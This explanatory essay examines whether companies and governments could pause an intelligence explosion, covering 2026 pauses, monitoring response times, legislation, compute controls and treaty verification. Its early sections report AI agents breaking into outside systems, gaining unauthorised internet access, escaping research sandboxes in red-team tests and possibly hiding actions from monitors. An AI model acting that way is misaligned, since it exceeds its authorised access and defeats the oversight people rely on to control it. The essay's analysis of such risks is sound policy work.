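OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. This time the company stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It seems to have done so on the day of the incident. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, eleven days later.

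This pause came closer than any other that year to interrupting recursive self-improvement. A company that stops training a model can still use it for AI research, but if the company also stops using it internally, the model can't help build its successor.

OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways that nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. Outsiders can't yet confirm how much safer this made the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

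On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

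Shelving a release costs a company sales, so it is good evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. It is much weaker evidence that a company could restrain an intelligence explosion, which would happen mostly inside the company. OpenAI, for example, could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers and still use it for research.

### How long the companies took to notice

In most of these cases, noticing the trouble took the company longer than responding to it.

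| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | July | Up to about four months |
| OpenAI's agents gain access to an Australian government portal | June | August | One to three months |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Seven to nine days |
| An OpenAI research model gains internet access | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Under a day |

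(The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's report on the Anthropic breaches.) Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools.

Governments and the public found out even later. OpenAI told the Australian government about the portal on 10 September, at least ten days after it learned of the access. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. A regulator that depended on these companies' reports would have started responding weeks or months after the event, and drafting an order would have taken more time.

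OpenAI has since set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would cut the response time to about an hour, compared with at least a week in July. The apparent same-day response in September suggests that OpenAI's responses have become faster.

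But the hour starts only when the monitors detect something. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said its later tests revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

If an explosion takes months, even July's delay might be tolerable, because a company that notices after a week can still stop most of what follows. Only an explosion lasting hours could be too fast for a one-hour response, and the growth models offer little support for one that fast. The premise about speed therefore looks weak for companies, as long as somebody is watching the right systems and wants to stop them.

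### Calls for a slower pace

In August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic mentioned the letter in a post on 31 August and distinguished two kinds of pacing. It said a company can put safety ahead of speed on its own, but preventing a race to the bottom requires companies and governments to coordinate in ways that others can verify.

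Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the argument on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet.

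Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from them, so extra time had become more valuable. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
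3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Agreeing was easy, since outside evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. But they let rivals check whether a company has slowed down, and an agreement on pace is unlikely to last without such checks.

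Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. OpenAI's two pauses with known dates totaled 25 days, and it restarted the large run less than six weeks after tracing the attack on Hugging Face.

### Pressure to keep going

Rivals kept releasing models during OpenAI's pauses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg, a week before OpenAI restarted its large run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's broader pause and ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported. These companies must have done most of the training beforehand, so the timing doesn't prove that they sped up because OpenAI had stopped.

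OpenAI was also under pressure from investors, some of whom were disappointed that Anthropic was growing much faster. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. That OpenAI paused despite this pressure suggests that competition doesn't always prevent restraint.

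Anthropic's main safety commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause training if its models became too powerful for the company to control. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, according to Axios. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest support in the record for Vinge's argument about rivalry, because a company that took the danger seriously decided against pausing alone.

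Yet Anthropic froze its training environments two months later and paused some of them again in the summer. A company that withdraws a pledge can evidently still hold back, but others lose a public standard they could judge it by. Anthropic's later pauses were also far smaller than the one it had promised.

Some powerful people opposed a general slowdown. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported. On 14 September Axios quoted President Trump as saying that the only AI guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", although on 29 September he and six company heads signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

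Neither man argued that restraint was impossible. Zuckerberg's example was a company that had restrained itself, and Trump was describing what he didn't want to do. Their objections are evidence that coordination will be politically difficult, but not that an intelligence explosion is inherently unstoppable.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" this had caused. The company used the time to move technical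 staff to safety work and build more secure computing systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities.

Amodei made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. They rose 15.9% that Monday, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month before it went public, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

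The blog's main complaint is that outsiders can't check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and only Anthropic decides when it is satisfied. Readers had raised a similar doubt about OpenAI in August. Liu quotes one who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The blog's author believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing finished products on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

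Anthropic also introduced a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought that even this short wait would limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement.

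The rule sets a minimum length for each round of the self-improvement loop. In the growth calculation with three-month rounds, the pace of progress rises tenfold after nine rounds, in month 27. Adding 14 days to every round would postpone that point by at most about four months. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by up to 18 to 27 months. The real delays would be shorter, because older models and people would keep doing research during each wait.

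A fixed two-week wait slows the loop most when growth is fastest, because it adds about 15% to a three-month round but doubles a two-week one. But if only Anthropic follows the rule, rivals gain two weeks on it in every round.

### Whether they would stop during an explosion

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to stop training and were able to do so. Their systems still depended on computers that the companies controlled, and no model prevented its owner from pausing it. This is good evidence that neither competition nor the models' abilities had already made restraint impossible. But AI progress wasn't yet accelerating on its own, so nobody was trying to stop an intelligence explosion already under way.

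A pause also sets a company back further once an intelligence explosion is under way. In the 17-month growth example, software quality takes four and a half months to double at the start. A company that stopped for two weeks at that stage would fall about 7% behind a rival that carried on. By the ninth doubling, which takes half a month, the same pause would leave the rival's software almost twice as good. A company's willingness to pause for two weeks in August 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether it would do so that late in an intelligence explosion.

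In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He instead proposed a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers.

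OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is some evidence for this. But leading also means advancing the technology, and Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence. He considers even the practices at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate. Rivals seem most likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice, and a long pause during an intelligence explosion would require a great deal.

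On 30 November, OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

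They didn't say who would check that companies kept to the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei's answer is legislation under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release.

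## What governments could do, and how quickly

A public agency can block a training run only if a legislature has given it the power to do so. Recent AI laws took one to five years to go from a first text to taking effect. In Chan and colleagues' growth example, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold in 17 months.

### Response times and self-improvement rounds

The table compares some real response times with the self-improvement loop. It counts the complete rounds that would fit into each one if a round took three months or only a week. (The counts are arithmetic for illustration, not a published forecast.)

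| Response | Time taken | Three-month rounds | One-week rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | 7–9 days | 0 | 1 |
| White House accord, from signing to its last agreed deadline | About 4 months | 1 | 17 |
| California's frontier AI law, from introduction to effect | Just under 12 months | 3 | 51 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | About 22 months | 7 | 95 |
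| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | About 63 months | 21 | 275 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2026. If an explosion like the one in the example had begun on the day of the proposal, the pace would have risen tenfold by September 2022. The European Parliament settled its position on the text nine months after that, in June 2023.

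California's legislature took about a fifth as long, partly because it could reuse work on a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. None of these lawmakers thought they had to act before an imminent intelligence explosion, so the table probably overstates how long they would need in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But paying out money is simpler than deciding what counts as dangerous AI research, and nobody in the Senate voted against that law.

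The one-week column is an extreme case, because companies would have to design, train and test each new generation of AI researchers within days. If they could, even a four-month response would come far too late. If each round took three months, an institution that worked at the accord's speed would miss only one round and could still interfere with most of the explosion.

Once progress runs at ten times today's pace, a two-week pause delays as much progress as a twenty-week pause would now, and waiting two weeks before pausing allows that much progress to happen. Officials would still work at their current speed, so they would need about twenty weeks to examine two weeks of new results as thoroughly as they do now.

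### Laws that only need a trigger

Brussels spent most of the 63 months deciding on the rules and phasing them in. A government can do that work in advance by passing a law that specifies what officials will measure, which reading triggers action, and what order they can then issue.

Suppose a law requires companies to report their pace of progress every month, and a doubling of the starting pace triggers a review. Officials get a week to check the figures and another week to order a pause, so the order takes effect at most six weeks after the pace doubles. In the 17-month example, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months and reaches ten times its starting value seven and a half months later. When the order takes effect, the pace is only about 2.3 times its starting value. A legislature that started drafting only after the same reading, and worked as fast as California's, would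 finish more than four months after the pace had reached ten times its starting value.

In this case, the response time R falls from twelve months to six weeks, even though nobody involved thinks or works any faster. This seriously weakens the claim that an intelligence explosion must happen too fast for any government to respond.

Choosing the trigger is hard. A law that took effect when the pace doubled would have come very close to halting the industry after the speed-up of April 2024, which led to no explosion. It might also have halted Anthropic when the company declared its threshold met in November 2026, and nobody yet knows whether that would have been a false alarm. A trigger at five times the starting pace would avoid most such mistakes, but in the example it would leave less than two months before the pace reached ten times its starting level, barely enough for the six-week procedure.

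Lawmakers could make the choice easier by attaching mild measures to low readings and severe ones to high readings. For instance, the law might require weekly reports and more inspectors if the pace doubled, and a temporary halt if it quadrupled. Companies and politicians would be more likely to tolerate a false alarm at the lower level, because it would only be an annoyance.

### Powers and agreements at the end of 2026

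The European Commission can already demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require its maker to limit its availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would hurt sales, but it wouldn't stop the company's internal research.

It isn't clear how far the Act covers that internal work. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But the same passage says the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", should always be subject to the relevant rules. A company and a regulator could argue for months about whether the exclusion applies to a model that only does AI research.

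*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found this kind of ambiguity in American and European rules. It also identified two other gaps: companies assess their compliance at fixed points while their internal systems keep changing, and regulators know far less about those systems than the companies do. The timing gap would widen during an intelligence explosion, because a company that assessed a model in January might have a much more capable one by April.

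California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers internal use. By default, large developers must send the state a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If each new generation of models took three months, a summary could be a whole generation out of date. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Both laws mainly require disclosure, which could help a state notice trouble sooner, but neither sets up a system for pacing research.

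Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would not override stronger state laws.

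Doug Fiefia, a Utah state lawmaker, objected to another proposal that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three years is more than twice the 17 months modelled for the explosion, so a ban on state laws that began on the same day as the explosion would outlast it.

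Voters have pushed for faster action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. The law firm considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain because a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a single panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

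The White House has relied on its accord with six companies. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the main commitments as internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, none of them legally binding. The companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

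If the companies keep to these dates, the accord will have produced auditors in about three months, far sooner than any of the laws. Voluntary agreements are quick because only the signatories have to agree. For the same reason, a company can leave when the commitments become burdensome, and they would be very burdensome during an intelligence explosion. The published milestones cover monitoring and compliance and don't commit anyone to slow down.

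In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

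Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

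A warning channel could help one country learn of an intelligence explosion or an AI's escape days or weeks sooner, if the country that sees it first is willing to tell the other. It would not limit development. Disputes over chips also continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

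### Watching and pacing the companies

Most proposals for restraint begin with better information. Besides the standard reports mentioned earlier, Chan and his co-authors suggest that independent evaluators could examine AI systems before a company starts using them internally. Inspectors could also work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors already do at nuclear power plants. Another federal agency supervises national banks in a similar way. An inspector at an AI company could see unreleased models, read the monitoring alerts and ask staff what had changed that week. The strictest requirements would apply only to companies that are at the frontier of automating AI research or have automated more of it than a set threshold.

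Inspectors may find a problem but lack the power to stop it. They may also lose their independence, because they rely on the company's staff to explain systems that few outsiders understand, and may hope to work there later. If a high reported figure would trigger a pause, a company also has an incentive to choose a method of measurement that gives a low one. Governments would therefore need several indicators that are hard to distort all at once, such as test scores, computing budgets and the number of AI agents at work.

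With that information, a regulator could cap how fast capabilities increase. If the cap held software quality to one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting rate in the 17-month example, the nine doublings would take about 40 months. Every doubling would still happen, but society would have nearly two more years to test the new generations and write rules for them.

A cap requires a measure of capability that people accept, and current measures are imprecise. For instance, METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the previous pace. A company that had exceeded a cap by 50% could plausibly attribute the excess to measurement error.

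If the cap applies only to finished models, companies could also keep finding improvements and hold them back until the next period. The unused improvements would accumulate, and once a company broke the rule or the rule expired, they would cause the kind of sudden jump in capability that makes an explosion hard to handle. To prevent this, a regulator has to limit the research itself, which mostly means limiting what the computers do.

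### Controlling the computers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can count chips, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Suppliers can also refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, whereas nobody can withhold an idea that is already public. Governments could use these features to see who can train large models, to direct computing power towards safer uses, and to enforce rules.

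Chan and colleagues apply this to automated research by proposing closer oversight of the data centres that run it, and procedures agreed in advance with operators for pausing particular research workloads. In practice, operators would have to tell the authorities which customers run large amounts of AI research. When a trigger condition was met, the government would order the operator to suspend those jobs, and inspectors would check power use and network traffic to confirm that they had stopped. Hospitals and banks that used the same data centre could carry on. This would partly solve the problem that a government might be unwilling to switch off AI because too much else depends on it.

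A government limit on AI research would work only if data centre operators could tell research from other uses. A million AI agents doing research and a million answering customers look alike, because in both cases a data centre is running a language model. A company with its own data centres could also label research as something else, so the authorities would need access to its records as well as its electricity meter.

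Efficiency gains cause a deeper problem for any limit based on compute. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10^26 operations. If software improvements halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every 4.5 months, then in 15 months a model as capable as one that just reaches the threshold today will need only 10^25 operations. After the nine doublings in the growth example, it would need about 2 × 10^23. A law written for the most dangerous models at the start of an explosion would miss equally capable ones long before the explosion ended.

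Regulators could lower the threshold as software improved, but they would soon have to supervise hundreds of companies, and later universities and hobbyists. The threshold also counts only training, so regulators would miss an explosion that came from running many AI researchers rather than from one huge training run. A limit on the total computing power that one company may devote to AI research would address the danger better.

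Hardware controls remain useful even as AI becomes more efficient. A company with a hundred times as many chips as another can apply each efficiency improvement to all of them, so the leading systems will probably still come from the largest data centres. Compute limits therefore seem most useful in the first months of an explosion, when the most capable AI exists in only a few places. After that, the same capabilities spread to smaller machines, and a government has to rely on whatever other measures it prepared during those months.

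Some chips also evade export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but licenses some sales, and Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A country that can't track all the chips it exports would struggle to prove that a foreign laboratory had stopped using them.

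### Verified agreements

Amodei and the military staff whom Chalmers met all objected that rivals would carry on. A treaty could answer that objection only if each side could check on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

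Under an inspection system, each country could declare its large data centres and the work they do. The chips or attached devices would record enough about the actual work to show whether it matches the declaration, ideally without revealing the models themselves. Inspectors would examine the records and look for tampering, while whistleblowers and ordinary spying would help to find undeclared sites. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several largely independent checks at once.

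Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require new equipment in or around data centres. Baker and his co-authors cautioned that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined opponents. That would be very hard once an explosion had begun. If designing, making and installing the devices took three years, a treaty signed at the start of a 17-month run would have no working inspections until long after the run ended.

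A country that wanted the option of a treaty would have to fund verification research well before it knew whether it would use the results. Chan and colleagues recommend funding this research now. Citing *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, they support tools to check compliance with an agreed pace, treaties against destabilising development, and making clear in advance how countries would deter anyone who scaled up automated research.

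Confidentiality is another obstacle. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping competitors, and a government would be at least as wary of inspectors from a rival power. The monitoring devices might also have hidden functions, so each side would need to be able to examine them before letting them in.

### Threats of sabotage

Deterrence requires less trust than a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured nuclear destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attack power and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back because it expects this response. The strategy also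 includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own industry.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will use force to prevent it. If the forecast is right, governments would not be helpless, because a rival state could launch missiles without the company's cooperation. The forecast also gives a reason to expect restraint even from governments that dislike treaties.

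The threat works only if a rival notices the project in time. A software-driven explosion could happen in existing data centres, with no new construction for satellites to photograph. A spy would have to learn that the AI systems doing research there had become much better at it. States would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on which activities justify an attack, since nearly every large AI company now uses AI for research. If the limit is vague, states may attack harmless projects, and a determined state can advance in steps too small to fight over.

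*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack one another to enforce controls on AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Fear of attack might also push states to bury their data centres and hide their best models, which would make treaties harder to verify. The threat of sabotage could then achieve a short delay but prevent the longer one that a treaty might have secured.

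Guest and co-authors (2026) consider what the leading country could do. If other states believe that American AI threatens their survival, they may be more likely to take extreme preventive action, whether or not the belief is correct. The United States could lower that risk by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise alone would convince few people, so the paper draws on research into how states make credible commitments.

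### Slowing an explosion or starting it sooner

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers two ways to gain time during an explosion. Governments and companies could slow it down directly, with measures like those above. They could also let it start earlier, while there are fewer chips to run AI researchers on, so that it takes longer.

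A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, illustrates why an early start might help. OpenAI's computing power doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, a company that began the explosion six months sooner would have half as many chips. If half as many chips meant half the pace, the 17 months in the example would become 34. Institutions would lose six months of preparation but gain 17 months during the explosion itself, when they would know much better what they were dealing with.

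Much of that gain could disappear, because companies would keep buying chips during the 34 months. The plan also requires governments to welcome faster automation now and trust that the later stages will be slower. If returns to research effort are higher than expected, governments will have brought the danger forward for little benefit. Slowing the explosion directly requires more from rivals, who have to agree to it, but a government can abandon the slowdown if it proves unnecessary.

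Because of this kind of uncertainty, the research institute RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, includes funding ways to see what AI developers at home and abroad are doing, technology to verify agreements, regulators who understand AI, and emergency plans.

RAND compares seven broad strategies, from acceleration to a verified worldwide moratorium. In the harshest, the United States halts its own frontier development and stops foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. The choice depends partly on whether countries can cooperate to restrain AI and whether one country can suppress another's programme, both of which RAND treats as open questions. If cooperation fails, restraint requires coercion. If suppression fails too, some actors can continue dangerous work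 while others hold back.

Keeping options open is sensible as long as somebody eventually chooses. Several options expire, as verification equipment shows, and a government could keep preparing for so long that the explosion happens before it decides. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

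### Whether AI could speed up governments

AI might also shorten the response times in the table. Chan and colleagues want governments to work out how to use AI safely in making policy. An AI system could read company reports as they arrive, compare them with electricity use, draft an order and list the likely objections within minutes. That would help most with noticing a problem and preparing a response.

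Deciding is harder to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological progress squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

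Some delays come from rules. After Pfizer and BioNTech had trial results for their Covid-19 vaccine, almost a month passed before a key American advisory meeting on its emergency use. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead may have contributed to the delay. No AI system can shorten that notice period, but a legislature can do so before an emergency.

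Suppose California spent six of its twelve months on research and drafting and the other six on hearings, votes and waiting periods (an invented split). Even if AI did the research and drafting instantly, the law would still take six months. In the 17-month example, that would be quick enough if the legislature began at the start, but only just quick enough if it waited for the pace to double.

A government could get bad advice if it relies on the same kind of AI system it is trying to restrain. A misaligned model could understate the danger, and a company might influence a model it supplies. Officials would need systems from several developers and enough expertise of their own to notice bad advice. Otherwise, AI advice would help them respond faster but leave them with less control over the decision.

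### Abuse of the power to stop

A government that can halt AI research at a few hours' notice can use that power for its own benefit. Chan and his co-authors warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Even a short exemption would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. In the 17-month example, a company that kept working through its rivals' two-month halt near the end would finish with software several times better than theirs.

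Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could weaken the checks that branches of government and rival states place on one another. A president or ruling party with sole access to the most capable AI might use it to evade courts and elections. Someone who worries mainly about this might reasonably prefer several competing companies to a single authority that could halt AI development, even though several companies are harder to stop.

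Ordinary safeguards would slow the response. A court hearing before every order, for example, might add weeks to R. Lawmakers could instead let officials act first and require a review soon afterwards. The order might apply to every company above a published threshold and lapse after 30 days unless a court renewed it. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a 30-day order would hold back about as much progress as we now make in ten months, so the review would have to cover who received exemptions as well as whether the alarm was real.

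## Whether rivals hold back: past technologies and war games

A law or treaty that slows one developer achieves little if its rivals carry on. Vinge thought they always would, and that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His reasoning should apply to any technology that gives its owner an advantage, so we can check it against technologies that governments and scientists have tried to hold back.

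The claim would be false if nobody else went ahead, or if somebody did but so late or on such a small scale that holding back was still worthwhile.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, and other scientists feared that the bacterium might infect people. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone several kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

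No law required anyone to observe the moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, everyone did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. A scientist who broke it would have gained little more than an earlier publication and risked losing grants and the respect of colleagues. No inspectors enforced it, but few laboratories could do the work, and the people in them knew one another.

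The rewards grew once companies saw that bacteria could make insulin. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet certified. A reporter for the journal *Science* revealed the breach later that year. The start-up Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building the human insulin gene chemically. It won the race in 1978, while a team from Harvard had to take its natural DNA to a high-security laboratory in England. The rules changed how people made insulin but didn't stop them from making it.

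### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, but at around the same time it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff.

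The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

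This is the best historical case for Vinge's argument, because the United States stopped while the Soviet Union secretly sped up. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured the old American sites in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet program and also removed one reason for continuing it.

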